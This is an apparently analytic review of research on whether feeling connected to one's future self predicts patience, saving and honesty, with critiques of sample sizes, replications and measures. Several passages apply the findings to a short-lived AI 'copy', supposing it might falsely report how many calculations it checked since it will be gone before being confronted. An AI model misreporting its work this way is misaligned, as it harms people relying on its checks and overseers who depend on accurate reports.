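Only similarity predicted patience in both comparisons. Felt connection, which is closer to what the theory is about, predicted patience in one comparison but had almost no relation to it in the other, which had more students. The researchers kept similarity for their later studies because it had worked best in the first one. This was sensible, but choosing the question with the strongest result out of four tends to exaggerate that first result, and the later correlations were lower.

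The result for caring is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, which holds that connected people are patient because they care about their future selves. In the first session, similarity correlated only 0.14 with caring about the future self, which was not significant even with 164 students. Perhaps nearly everybody claims to care about their future, so the answers barely vary. If not, concern does not seem to explain the link between similarity and patience, or at least not concern that people can report.

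Hershfield (2011) argued in a later review, *Future self-continuity*, that it also matters how vividly people imagine their future self and whether they see it positively. Someone can feel similar to their future self without doing either. A lonely man who expects to be just as lonely at sixty would choose circles that almost completely overlap, but he might not much want to save for the man he pictures. The national survey cannot distinguish him from someone who is happily settled, because its question also asked about similarity, even though it used the word "connectedness".

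### How subtraction can create a similarity effect

Some researchers measure similarity indirectly, by having people rate their traits as they are now and as they expect them to be in ten years, then subtracting one rating from the other. *Does Perceived Similarity Between Present and Future Self Predict Well-Being?* (Weidmann, Alabdullah and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong, though its case concerned life satisfaction, not choices about money.

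Suppose one woman rates her energy at 9 out of 10 and expects it to be 9 in ten years, while another rates hers at 5 and hopes for 8. The differences are 0 and 3, so the first woman counts as more similar to her future self. If energetic people are happier in general, she will probably be happier too, and similarity will seem to predict happiness even if it has no effect on it. The problem is worse near the top of the scale, because someone at 9 has almost no room to improve.

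Reiff, Hershfield and Quoidbach had reported in 2020 that people with smaller differences were more satisfied with their lives ten years later. They used six traits and a national sample of 4,963 Americans. Weidmann and colleagues reran the analysis and got the same result: one standard deviation more similarity went with 0.20 standard deviations more satisfaction. They then fitted an equation that lets each rating have its own effect:

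Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

Z is later satisfaction, X is the average rating of the present self, and Y is the average rating of the future self. If similarity matters, satisfaction should be highest when X equals Y, whether both are 3 or both are 9, and fall as they move apart in either direction. In the data, satisfaction instead rose mainly with X, so people who rated their present selves higher were more satisfied later. A new sample of 1,250 students showed the same pattern, although simply subtracting one rating from the other had again seemed to show an effect of similarity. Some terms in the equation overlap so much that their separate contributions are uncertain, but neither sample met the standard criteria for a similarity effect.

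Weidmann and colleagues say that this does not discredit direct measures such as the circles, which involve no subtraction. The problem is more likely to affect the trait-word task from 2009, because it counts matches between two descriptions. Weidmann and colleagues also leave open whether a direct rating depends on how people see themselves now. A person who is pleased with herself may pick circles that nearly coincide because she sees nothing she wants to change.

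### Savings may come first

Money could influence the answers in a similar way. A tenant with an insecure job, for example, may have to move, retrain or start again in another city. If she says she will be quite different in five years, she may well be right. She also has no savings, because rent takes most of her pay. Her finances explain both her low rating and her lack of savings, and feeling closer to her future self would not give her more money to save.

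The national survey fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the theory. Average ratings rose from 56 among people with household incomes under $20,000 to 75 among those with $150,000 or more, and from 55 among the youngest adults to 83 among the oldest. White respondents averaged 74, Hispanic respondents 57 and Black respondents 52. A poor person might also give a low rating out of hope, since someone who expects her life to improve has reason to say she will be different. The survey had no question about why people chose their ratings.

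Age could affect how much people expect to change. Hershfield notes in a review that circumstances settle as people grow older, and that ten years is a smaller part of a life at 50 than at 20. Adjusting for age and income helps, but the survey's main controls did not include job security, health or the prospect of an inheritance, any of which could affect both savings and expected change.

Having savings may even make people feel more connected to their future selves. A woman with a paid-off house and a pension can picture her older self in comfort, which makes it more pleasant to identify with that self. Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues raised this possibility in 2009, and Hershfield and colleagues still could not rule it out in 2025. To find out, researchers have to change how close people feel to their future selves and see whether they then choose differently.

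## Does strengthening the connection make people more patient?

Researchers can test whether strengthening the connection makes people more patient by assigning them to groups at random. If they toss a coin to decide which students read that their personalities are about to change, the two groups should be alike on average in income, age and upbringing. Family money or a secure job then can't explain why one group chooses more patiently. Researchers can't rule out such explanations with a survey, however many people fill it in.

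A difference between the groups shows that something in the exercise affected people's choices, but not necessarily by changing how connected they felt to their future selves. A passage about personal change might also make a student gloomy, or less sure what she will want next year. Researchers therefore need to test whether the exercise changed felt connection (a manipulation check) and show that it changed little else. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to see and go along with it, which psychologists call a demand effect.

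### Telling people that they will or won't change

In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) ran the first experiments of this kind on people's own choices. They approached 141 students at a Midwestern university a week or two before graduation. All read a short passage that described graduation as a major event. According to one version, graduates' core identity changes more than anything else in their lives, and the traits that make them who they are will probably change radically. According to the other, core identity changes least, because those traits are fixed by the end of adolescence. Both versions cited research.

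The students then made eight choices between a gift certificate worth $120 in a week and one worth $120 to $240 in a year. One student would win a certificate, based on one of their eight choices drawn at random. Students who had read that they would stay the same wanted an average of $51 extra to wait the year (about 43% interest), and students who had read that they would change wanted $67 (about 56%). The passage made a difference, but even the students told they would stay the same wanted far more interest than any bank pays, so most of their impatience must have come from something else.

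People who expect to change may also be unsure of their future tastes, which could make them less willing to wait. A keen hiker might not wait a year for a camping shop voucher if she could lose interest in hiking by then. To test this explanation, Bartels and Urminsky gave 118 young adults similar passages and a list of 20 online shops. Half had to choose a shop immediately, while the other half could wait to choose until the certificate became valid. If uncertain tastes explained the effect, the passage should have mattered less to people who could choose later. People who could choose later were more patient overall, but the passage affected both halves about equally. However, with only about 30 people in each of the four groups, the study could have detected only a large difference between the halves.

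The researchers used two further samples, of 110 and 73 people, to test whether the passages changed anything else. On a six-point version of the circles scale, people's sense of connection to their self a year ahead averaged 4.13 after the passage about stability and 3.48 after the one about change. More than twenty other measures, including mood, thoughts of death and uncertainty about the future, showed no significant difference. This suggests that the passages mainly affected connection, but samples of that size could easily miss an effect half as large as the one on connection. People who read about change liked their future selves a little less and expected their tastes to shift a little more, though neither difference was significant.

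### Two reasons or ten

The purpose of Bartels and Urminsky's third study is harder for participants to guess. All 97 students read that experts disagree about whether identity is stable. The researchers then asked half of them how easily they could think of two reasons why their own identity would stay the same over the next year, and asked the other half about ten reasons. Nobody had to list any. Thinking of ten reasons sounds difficult, and people tend to take that difficulty as a sign that the claim is doubtful.

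The students who considered ten reasons felt slightly less connected to the person they would be in a year than those who considered two, with average ratings of 4.29 and 4.71. All the students then imagined wanting a laptop that cost $2,000 now and would fall to $1,000 over the next twelve months. After adjustment for how badly they needed a laptop, the two-reasons group chose to wait 1.8 months longer on average. In another hypothetical task, that group valued money a year away at about 65% of its face value, compared with 48% in the ten-reasons group.

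The effect on money looks too large for the proposed explanation. The two groups differed by about half a standard deviation in felt connection and by about two thirds of one in how they valued later money. In another of the paper's studies, Bartels and Urminsky measured connection in 57 students without trying to change it, and three weeks later offered them gift cards. The correlation between connection and patience was only 0.29. If that figure also described what happens when one person's connection changes, a shift of half a standard deviation in connection should change patience by only about 0.15 standard deviations.

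The circles scale is noisy and the samples are small, which could explain the mismatch. Changes in one person's sense of connection may also affect patience more than differences between people do. But the exercise may have changed students' patience partly through something other than connection, for instance by making them feel less sure of themselves in general.

In an online study of 71 adults, the same trick affected how people valued money a year away (66% of face value against 54%) but had no significant effect over one month. Bartels and Urminsky would still expect an effect over short periods if people thought a change was imminent, as a student might on the day she graduates. None of their experiments tested this prediction, the one closest to the copy's situation on the morning of its only day.

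### Noticing what the money could do later

Bartels and Urminsky argued in 2015 that feeling connected to the future self restrains spending only when people notice what they are giving up. Suppose the student sees a jacket for $60. Her connection to herself at thirty can affect whether she buys it only if it occurs to her that the $60 could stay in her savings account.

This idea is attractive because it would explain why felt connection is so weakly related to how much people have saved. Most purchases may never prompt the comparison.

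Chandler and Kline Struhl tested the idea again on new participants for SCORE, a project that repeats published findings from many fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues) reports the project's main results. FORRT's replication atlas entry for the 2015 paper, *To Know and to Care*, records the 2026 attempt as failed. As in earlier research, people were less willing to buy something when the other uses for their money were obvious, but how connected they felt to their future selves did not change this.

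The part of the finding that replicated therefore does not involve the future self. One failed replication does not refute the rest, because it takes many more participants to show that one factor changes the effect of another than to show a difference between two groups, and the atlas entry gives no sample size. Chandler and Kline Struhl also did not test the 2011 claim that people become less patient when they feel less connected. Still, there is now less evidence that the link with saving is weak because people overlook trade-offs.

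### Meeting oneself at seventy

Other researchers tried to make the future self easier to picture. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues gave virtual reality headsets to 50 participants, aged about 20 on average. Each participant saw a virtual mirror with a reflection that moved when they moved. Half saw a digital version of their present face, and half saw that face as it might look at seventy, with wrinkles and grey hair.

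After taking off the headset, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 among a present for someone special, a retirement fund, a fun and extravagant occasion, and a checking account. Those who had seen the older face put an average of $172 into retirement, and the others put in $80. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

An obvious worry is a demand effect, in which students give the answer they think the researchers want. A student who has just watched a seventy-year-old version of herself nod, and then sees a retirement fund among her options, could easily guess the study's purpose. The money was imaginary, so she also lost nothing by giving the answer that seemed to be wanted.

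The researchers responded to this with a much better design in their second study. All 21 participants saw an old face in the mirror, either their own or that of another person of the same sex and race, and had three minutes to talk about how they resembled the person they saw. They had signed up for an hour, but the session ended after 45 minutes. The experimenter pretended to be surprised and suggested they fill the remaining time with a survey for other researchers. That survey contained the real test, which included 21 choices between sooner and later sums. The researchers paid out one of these choices at a third of its value.

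Participants who had seen their own aged face were more patient across the three tasks in the survey. Both groups had looked at an old person, so thinking about old age can't explain the difference. But the result just missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.056), and 21 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

The third study replaced the headset with a web page, where participants moved a slider to put between 0% and 10% of their salary into a pension. As the contribution rose, one group saw their aged face smile more, while the other saw their present face grow sadder. The researchers intended this as a nudge, and they report that people who saw their aged faces again favoured the future, as they did in a fourth study with a community sample. But anyone who prefers to see their own face look happy would have saved more in the first group and less in the second, whatever they felt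 about their future self.

### Nearly 50,000 savers in Mexico

Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023), in *Saving for retirement*, tested whether showing people their aged faces makes them save real money. The participants were all 48,853 customers of a Mexican pension fund who used a particular mobile app. In August 2018, the researchers sent a random half of them eight messages inviting them to meet their future selves. The messages linked to a page that took a selfie, aged it by about 20 years, and asked how much they wanted to save so that the person in the picture could live well. The other half received ordinary reminders to save, at the same times.

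| Step | Invited to see an aged photo (24,427) | Ordinary reminders (24,426) |
|---|---|---|
| Visited the photo page | 11,092 (45%) | not offered |
| Took a selfie | 6,843 (28%) | not offered |
| Clicked through from the photo to the savings app | 2,585 (10.5%) | not offered |
| Made a one-time contribution | 412 (1.7%) | 355 (1.5%) |

Thousands of people took a picture, and more than 2,500 went on to the place where they could save. Yet the invited group had only 57 more one-time contributors than the other group. If the researchers had measured only clicks, or had asked people whether they meant to save more, the photos might have seemed very successful.

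Even the 57 need some caution. Before the trial, Robalino and colleagues publicly registered two main outcomes: whether people signed up for regular deposits, and whether they made any voluntary contribution. Neither differed significantly between the groups. The researchers later added a separate comparison of one-time contributions because they realised it was of practical interest. That difference is significant at the 5% level, but they warn that they examined many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

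The invited group paid in about 1.68 million pesos that month, 54% more than the other group's roughly 1.09 million. The difference is about 24 pesos per person invited, or a little over one US dollar. Because so few people contributed, a few large deposits could account for much of the gap, and Robalino and colleagues advise caution about these totals too.

The trial may also understate the effect of seeing an aged photo, because 72% of the invited group never took a selfie. If the whole effect came from those who did, it would be about 0.8 percentage points among them, compared with 0.2 across the whole invited group. Some willing savers may have given up because the photo page was outside the savings app.

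None of this shows that people saved *because* they felt closer to their future selves, since the researchers did not measure how close people felt. They acknowledge that the photos may just have made people pay more attention to the decision. Curiosity drew many of them in. Messages like "How will you look in old age?" brought in 44% of the first visits, while messages that stressed limited time brought in only 17%.

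### A duty to the future self

If the future self is like another person, people might save for that self out of duty. Christopher Bryan and Hal Hershfield tested this in a field experiment, published in 2012, that measured saving from an employer's records. Some employees received a conventional appeal to their long-term interests. Others read that their future selves depended on them and that they had a responsibility to provide for those selves. The appeal to responsibility increased saving more, but only among people who already felt close to their future selves.

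Parfit compares the young smoker to someone who harms a friend's aged parent. If saving is likewise a duty to another person, we would expect the appeal to work even on people who feel distant from their later selves. Perhaps it doesn't because people feel the duty only towards a self they already care about, just as most of us feel more responsible for our relatives than for strangers.

But Bryan and Hershfield only measured how close people felt to their future selves and did not change it, so the employees who responded to the appeal may have differed from the rest in some other way, such as being more conscientious. Bryan and Hershfield's finding also resembles the 2015 claim that failed in SCORE, because in both cases whether something else works is supposed to depend on how connected people feel. The finding needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

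### Talking to an artificial future self

In *Future You* (2024), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked young adults about their lives and goals, then had them chat with a language model that played them at sixty. Afterwards, the participants reported less anxiety and a stronger connection to their future selves than a control group did.

These are feelings reported shortly after the chat, so they don't show whether anyone went on to save more or study harder. The demand problem is also about as bad as it could be, since people who have just talked to "themselves" at sixty can easily guess why they are being asked how connected they feel. The Mexican trial is a reason not to assume that people who enjoy meeting their future self will do much for that self.

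### Imagining a particular event

The strongest experimental evidence comes from an exercise called episodic future thinking. Before choosing between sooner and later rewards, people imagine a specific event in their own future, such as a friend's wedding in two months. The exercise doesn't have to mention identity.

Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit's *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* combined 174 effects from 48 articles on choices about money and about health, such as smoking and eating. The average effect was g = 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. If patience follows a bell curve, the average person who did the exercise was more patient than about 67% of those who didn't.

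Journals tend to publish successes, which inflates averages of this kind. Rösch and colleagues therefore searched for unpublished experiments, which supplied 16% of the effects, and the result remained stable when they adjusted for any remaining bias. They also rated how easily participants in each study could have guessed its purpose, and concluded that demand effects are unlikely to explain the whole result. These checks make the result more reassuring than those of the small studies of identity, though raters could only estimate what participants suspected.

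These 174 effects are not evidence that felt identity causes patience, because the exercise could work without changing c, the tie to the later self in the simple model V = d × c × u. A woman who pictures the wedding may remember that she will need money for the trip, which raises the benefit, u. Rösch and colleagues note that people also judge vividly imagined events more likely to happen, which would raise d, the factor for time and risk. Or she may start thinking further ahead.

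These explanations fit the results at least as well as identity does. The effect was stronger when people imagined pleasant events, and when the events related to the delayed reward. If the exercise worked by making the later self feel like the same person, it isn't obvious why pleasant events should work better, because a woman is as much herself at a funeral in two months as at a wedding. Rösch and colleagues tested ten features of the experiments that might explain why some effects were larger than others, but a change in felt connection was not one of them.

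Imagining an event might still strengthen people's connection to the self who will live through it, and this could explain part of the effect. To find out, researchers would have to measure connection before and after the exercise, and compare the exercise with others that raise only u or only d.

### Which experiments have held up

Imagining specific events has the strongest support, from dozens of studies by different groups. The aged photos had a small effect in one very large test with real money, but on an outcome the researchers had not registered in advance, and the cause of the effect is unknown. The claim about noticing trade-offs failed its recorded replication.

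Bartels and Urminsky tested the theory most directly, by changing what people believed about their own stability. In all four of these experiments, people led to expect more change in themselves were less patient, and in two of them participants' choices could win them a real gift certificate. But each experiment had between 71 and 141 participants, and the same two researchers designed them all. The results make it plausible that expecting to become a different person makes people somewhat less patient over a year, but the experiments are too small to show how much less.

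## Do people who feel less connected to their future selves lie and cheat more?

Lying, like spending, often brings the benefit now and the trouble later. A student who pads an expense claim by $50 gets the money this week, while the guilt, the worry and perhaps an awkward meeting with an accountant come later. In the simple model V = d × c × u, those later troubles are a negative u, and a weak tie to the later self (a low c) makes them count for less, just as it does a pension. Suppose the student would pay $80 not to feel the guilt. If we leave out d, the guilt counts for $64 when c is 0.8, which is more than the $50 gain, so she claims honestly. When c is 0.4, it counts for only $32, so she pads the claim.

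In *Short horizons and tempting situations*, Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson (2012) proposed a link between feeling less connected to one's future self and behaving dishonestly, and looked for it in five groups of people. They argue that people who feel more connected to their future selves can better anticipate how guilty or ashamed they will feel. If they are right, this connection matters to other people too, because lies usually harm someone other than the liar.

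People tend to feel guilty about a lie within hours, and nearly everyone feels close to the person they will be tonight, yet the circles scale asks about the self ten years from now. Hershfield and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but keep the ten-year span because, as in 2009, answers about a nearer self would bunch near the top of the scale. The theory still has to explain why feelings about a distant self should predict whether people tell a lie they would feel guilty about the same evening.

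### What people say they would do

In Study 1a, 147 adults from an online pool considered six business dilemmas. In one, they could vote for their company to open a mine that would damage the environment but make a lot of money and earn them a large bonus. In another, they could market a profitable food with known health hazards. They rated whether they would do so from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"), then filled in the circles scale. The average rating was 1.90. People who felt more similar to their future selves were less willing to act unethically. The correlation was −0.17, so similarity accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers. Adjusting for age hardly changed the result (−0.16), though age was a slightly better predictor than similarity.

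Study 1b used the same dilemmas with 214 adults. The researchers ran it after Studies 1a to 4, so it is effectively a repeat of the first study. They made one change to the scale, instructing people to think of their personality, values, ambitions and so on. The coefficient was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

These people also used the circles to show how similar they felt to the person they had been ten years earlier. Those who felt similar to their future selves tended to feel similar to their past selves too (a correlation of 0.47), but similarity to the past self had no correlation with their answers to the dilemmas. If the circles merely picked out people with settled lives, or people who prefer overlapping circles, similarity to the past self should have predicted those answers about as well as similarity to the future self did. Two measures of how far people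 fell short of the person they wanted to be or ought to be didn't predict their answers either.

Still, all of this concerns what people say they would do. Someone who wants to make a good impression may both reject the poisonous mine and present herself as steady, without being any more honest than other people.

In Study 2, 145 adults rated bargaining tactics from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 7 ("very appropriate"). The analysis covered the 13 tactics that people generally condemn, such as promising concessions one won't make, misrepresenting information, and bribing people for information about an opponent. People who felt more similar to their future selves rated these tactics less appropriate, again with a coefficient of −0.17.

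The same people rated how well 12 statements about weighing immediate and future consequences described them. Those who felt more connected to their future selves scored slightly higher on considering future consequences (0.16). When the researchers put both measures into one equation, considering future consequences predicted disapproval (−0.33), while the coefficient for connection fell to −0.12 and was no longer significant. They took this as a sign that connection increases disapproval by making people think about future consequences.

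In their data, this seems to be at most a minor part of the explanation. The path through consequences accounts for about 0.05 (0.16 × 0.33) of the original 0.17, which leaves roughly two thirds of the link unexplained. The 95% confidence interval for that path ran from −0.0932 to −0.0002, so it barely excluded zero. It is also a guess that feeling close to the future self comes first. People who habitually think ahead may feel close to their older selves because they think about them so often. Hershfield and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

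### A lie worth ten dollars

In Study 3, participants had a real opportunity to lie. The researchers had 176 students at Northwestern University fill in the circles scale, then invited only those who scored in the top and bottom quarters to a laboratory session. Thirty of those who came played a deception game adapted from one the economist Uri Gneezy published in 2005.

Each student sat in a separate cubicle and learned that she was paired with an anonymous partner elsewhere in the room. She saw two ways to split $20. Option A gave her $5 and her partner $15, and Option B did the reverse. Her partner would pick the option without knowing which was which, guided only by a message from her. She could send one of two messages:

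- Option A will earn you more money than Option B. (This was true.)
- Option B will earn you more money than Option A. (This was a lie.)

Before she chose, the screen told her that her partner had already committed to following her recommendation. This ruled out a strategy from the ordinary game, in which a student who expects her partner to distrust her might tell the truth to mislead him. Here she could be sure a lie would work, and it was worth exactly $10. The partner did not exist; every student was a sender and received $15.

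Of the students who felt distant from their future selves, 77% lied. Of those who felt close, 36% did.

That gap is large, but it comes from 27 people, after the researchers excluded three students who had misunderstood the game or suspected that their partner wasn't real. The exclusion makes sense, since a student who doesn't think her partner exists isn't deceiving anyone. In a group this small, though, three people could have changed the result, and the paper doesn't report which messages those three students sent.

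The paper gives only percentages, but the counts that fit them are 10 liars out of 13 in the distant group and 5 out of 14 in the other. The published chi-square test gives p = 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.054 for the same counts, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 0.054 figure is a new calculation and does not appear in the paper. If one more student in the distant group had told the truth, even the chi-square test would have given about 0.08.

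The comparison also leaves out the middle half of the scale. Comparing only the extremes is an efficient way to detect a link, but it makes the link look stronger than it would among ordinary people, most of whom are not close to either end.

The game does resemble the copy's situation in that lying carries little or no risk of punishment. The students lied anonymously, and the copy will be gone before anyone can confront it about a false report. Hershfield and colleagues suggest that the students who felt close to their future selves held back because they would have to live with the guilt, which the copy could feel for an afternoon at most.

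### Not turning up

The same study also measured whether students kept a promise. Eighty-five students had signed up for the session, and the researchers treated signing up as a promise to attend. In the group that felt close to their future selves, 73% attended (33 of 45), compared with 50% (20 of 40) in the group that felt distant. Hershfield and colleagues call this perhaps their most striking finding.

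This result is hard to accept as evidence of dishonesty. A student who oversleeps has let someone down, but she has deceived them only if she signed up without meaning to come. The obvious alternative explanation is that the students who felt less connected to their future selves were less organised.

Study 4 measured conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes organisation and diligence, in another group of Northwestern students and found a correlation of only 0.02 with the circles scale. So disorganised students do not seem to feel especially distant from their future selves. But poor self-control could also keep someone in bed, and students with less self-control did feel a little more distant (a correlation of 0.23).

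Another reading also favours the theory but involves no deceit. Signing up requires nothing of a student today but an hour of her time later. If she cares little about her future self, she may agree readily and then be reluctant to give up the hour when the day comes.

If missing the appointment was a sign of dishonesty, the lying result probably understates the difference between the groups. Half of the distant students missed theirs, so they never had the chance to lie in the game.

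### Two words that nobody knows

Study 4 is the best of the set. Its 117 students covered the whole range of the circles scale and did a task in which they could cheat for money.

The students first filled in a questionnaire on self-control, then a 60-item personality inventory called the HEXACO, and then the circles scale. They then found an envelope on the desk containing $4. They had 15 minutes to unscramble eight sets of letters into English words, and would lose 50 cents for each set they failed to solve. (Eight is the number given in the paper, but nine sets are printed there.) They had to solve each set before moving to the next.

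The first anagram, EFLORW, was easy and makes "flower". The second, ADELMN, makes "menald", a word that no participant knew when other researchers piloted the task. The third to sixth were easy again, but the seventh makes "capric", which nobody in the pilot knew either. An honest student would therefore get stuck at the second anagram, report one solution at most, and take 50 cents.

When time was up, students typed in how many words they had solved in order, then took their own pay from the envelope. The computer recorded their answers under anonymous codes. The researchers scored students 0 if they claimed at most one word, 1 if they claimed two to six, and 2 if they claimed seven or more, which meant claiming both impossible words. The average score was 0.76, so between 38% and 76% of the students cheated.

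Students who felt more similar to their future selves cheated less. The correlation was −0.33, so answers to the circles scale accounted for about 11% of the variation in cheating. The 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the paper's figures, runs from about −0.48 to −0.16, or from about 23% of the variation to under 3%.

The HEXACO's honesty-humility scale, which covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, correlated −0.35 with cheating. A single question about circles thus predicted cheating about as well as a set of questions written to measure honesty, which is remarkable if it holds up. The two measures correlated only weakly with each other (0.26). The coefficient for the circles was −0.30 after adjustment for self-control. After further adjustment for all six HEXACO traits, it was −0.25 and still clearly significant. Self-control no longer predicted cheating once the circles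 were in the equation.

The score may count some honest mistakes as cheating. A student who skipped ADELMN, solved the next four and reported five broke the rule about order, but she may simply have forgotten it. If such carelessness were common, more conscientious students should have had lower scores, but the correlation was only −0.01.

The students chose their circles before the anagrams, so cheating that day can't have affected their choice, but older habits might have. Someone who often cuts corners and dislikes that in himself may hope to be different at thirty, and so choose circles that barely touch. Hershfield and colleagues consider a related possibility, that people who feel continuous with their future selves avoid cheating so as not to give those selves an unethical identity. Under either explanation, the circles would predict cheating even if the students didn't discount later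 consequences.

They also suspect that the link holds mainly for minor or borderline temptations and might disappear when the rewards or social pressures are extreme. To the copy, writing that it checked forty calculations when it checked thirty would feel like a minor temptation, even if the footbridge later failed.

### A run of narrow results

Set side by side, the results have a peculiar pattern.

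| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Result for people who felt more similar to their future selves | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 147 | Unethical business decisions | Fewer (−0.17) | 0.04 |
| 1b | 214 | Unethical business decisions | Fewer (−0.23) | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 145 | Approval of dishonest bargaining | Less (−0.17) | 0.04 |
| 3 | 85 | Attendance at the session | 73% against 50% | 0.03 |
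| 3 | 27 | Lying for $10 | 36% against 77% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 117 | Claiming unsolvable anagrams | Less (−0.33) | below 0.001 |

Four of the six p-values lie between 0.03 and 0.04. Most should be much smaller if the effect is real and the samples are big enough to detect it reliably. With samples that are too small, some of the studies should find no significant effect. If the true correlation in the three surveys (1a, 1b and 2) is 0.2, the chance that all three would be significant is only about 40%, and the two comparisons in Study 3 would have to be significant as well.

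So either the researchers were somewhat lucky, or the paper doesn't report every test they ran. Around 2012, psychologists often tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, usually in good faith, and the paper mentions no analysis plan registered in advance. This doesn't prove that anything went wrong, but it is a reason to rely on Studies 1b and 4, whose results are too strong for a small choice of analysis to explain, and to treat the other studies as little more than hints.

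Of those two studies, only Study 4 measured behaviour, so the evidence that less connected people actually cheat more comes largely from 117 students at one university. Nobody seems to have directly replicated Study 4 in the more than ten years since, which is a serious gap.

Links between personality and cheating do not always carry over from one sample to the next. Honesty-humility was the strongest predictor of cheating in Study 4, but in *How often do you cheat?*, a more recent experiment with several opportunities to cheat, participants who cheated scored no differently on that trait from those who stayed honest. The circles scale used to measure future self-continuity might also fail to predict cheating in other samples.

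Neuroscience News' *When Good People Behave Badly* reprints the abstract of four studies by Oliver Sheldon and Ayelet Fishbach on negotiations, laboratory tasks and dilemmas at work. Anticipating a temptation to be dishonest made people more honest, but only under conditions that helped them see the conflict, such as feeling highly connected to their future selves. Connection was therefore a condition for anticipation to work, similar to its role in the claim about noticing trade-offs that failed in the SCORE project. In *Vividness of the future self predicts delinquency*, people who had met a digitally aged version of themselves cheated less often, but the experiment changed how vividly they saw the future self and did not compare people by how connected they already felt.

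### Good deeds over one week

The newest evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In *When Future Leads to a Moral Present*, Simic, Sacchi and Perugini (2025) followed 151 Italian adults for a week. Five times a day, a smartphone app asked them how related they felt to their future selves at that moment, how much they cared about various moral principles, and whether they had done anything moral since it last asked.

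Each person gave up to 35 reports, so the researchers could compare people with one another. They could also compare each person only with himself, as Bartels and Rips had done for patience.

Both comparisons showed a link for moral concerns, but only the comparison within each person showed one for moral acts. People reported more moral acts at times when they felt more connected to their future selves than usual. This held for acts to do with preventing harm or treating people fairly, but not for acts of loyalty or respect for authority. In an account for the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers give the example of participants who tried to help elderly people in a supermarket when they felt more related to their future selves.

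This fits Study 4 less well than it seems to. Hershfield and colleagues compared people with each other and found that the more connected ones cheated less. When Simic and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, the more connected people did not report more good deeds. Both results can be true, because a person may often help strangers with their shopping and still steal $3 from an envelope. The deeds were also self-reported, and people may differ in how small a kindness they think worth reporting.

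The order of events is also a problem. The app asked how people felt *now* and what they had done *since the last prompt*, so the good deed came before the feeling. Someone who has just helped an old man reach a shelf is probably pleased with herself, and may see more of the person she hopes to become. In that case, the deed would have caused the sense of connection.

Even so, the company needs this kind of comparison, within one person, for honesty as well as patience. But Simic and colleagues recorded the ordinary ups and downs of a week, and none of their participants had reason to think that the future self they were rating would never exist.

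## Does making people think of their future selves reduce dishonesty?

The last study in the 2012 paper on lying and cheating was its only experiment. Hershfield and colleagues randomly assigned 86 adults to one of two short writing tasks. One group of 46 read that, according to recent research, people stay very similar at the core over time, and then listed all the ways they would be the same in ten years. The other 40 listed their ideas about what the world would be like in ten years. Everyone then filled in the circles scale and rated the dishonest bargaining tactics from Study 2 on the same seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more approval.

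People who had written about themselves rated the tactics 2.61 on average, compared with 3.19 for people who had written about the world (a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, p = 0.046). The experiment measured only approval of the tactics, because participants had no chance to use them.

### A weak manipulation check

Random assignment supports the claim that the writing task changed people's judgments. Hershfield and colleagues also claim that it did so by making people feel closer to their future selves, which depends on the manipulation check. On the circles scale, the group that had written about themselves averaged 5.52 and the other group 4.93 (p = 0.08). If the task had no effect on how close people felt, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in twelve. The researchers call their manipulation "somewhat successful".

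The task may still have changed felt connection, since a p-value of 0.08 is not much weaker evidence than one of 0.046. The sizes of the two effects are harder to explain. The task raised circle ratings by about 0.38 standard deviations. In Study 2, the coefficient linking those ratings to approval of the same tactics was −0.17. If changing a person's felt connection changed their approval at the same rate, the task should have lowered approval by about 0.06 standard deviations (0.38 × 0.17). The actual difference was seven times as large. Correcting for noise in the circles scale would raise the expected difference only to about 0.1. Either chance exaggerated the effect on approval, or the task worked mostly through something other than felt connection.

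One possible explanation is that the comparison group did not write about themselves. Writing about yourself, at any age, may remind you of the kind of person you want to be. Thinking about the world in ten years may bring wars and job losses to mind and make underhanded dealing seem more forgivable. A third group writing about their present selves would have helped to test this.

Hershfield and colleagues ruled out differences in effort, since both groups wrote about 60 words. They also found no significant difference in ratings of tactics that most people accept, such as hiding one's feelings, and concluded that the task affected only judgments of unethical conduct. But the difference for acceptable tactics was about 0.2 standard deviations, and a sample of 86 people is too small to distinguish that from the 0.44 for unethical conduct.

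The researchers had planned to have the comparison group write about how they would be *unlike* their future selves. They dropped the idea after a pilot study, partly because other research had found that people who try to list their differences from someone end up thinking of similarities. The experiment therefore cannot show whether weakening people's connection to their future selves makes them more tolerant of dishonesty, which is what the company would most like to know about the copy.

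Siam, Kappes and colleagues (2023), in *(P)REP 2022*, registered a direct replication of this experiment on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers post plans and data. The public record contains no result, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. The lack of a published result isn't evidence either way, because student projects can go unpublished whether they succeed or fail.

### Letters to a future self

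Jean-Louis van Gelder, Hal Hershfield and Loran Nordgren used a better comparison group in *Vividness of the future self predicts delinquency*, from 2013. In their first study, every participant wrote a letter to their future self, either 20 years or three months away. They then read scenarios in which they could do something delinquent, and said what they would do. Those who had written to the more distant self made fewer delinquent choices.

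The researchers were interested in vividness (how clearly people can picture their future selves) rather than how close people feel to those selves.

Quinten (2020), in *Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making*, repeated the letter experiment with 314 people, 2.5 times as many as in the 2013 original, which therefore had about 125. She also repeated, with 463 people, a 2017 experiment by Monroe and colleagues in which people who wrote such a letter made less risky investments. *Letters to our Future Selves?* (2020), a journal article on both of her experiments, describes them as direct replications registered in advance.

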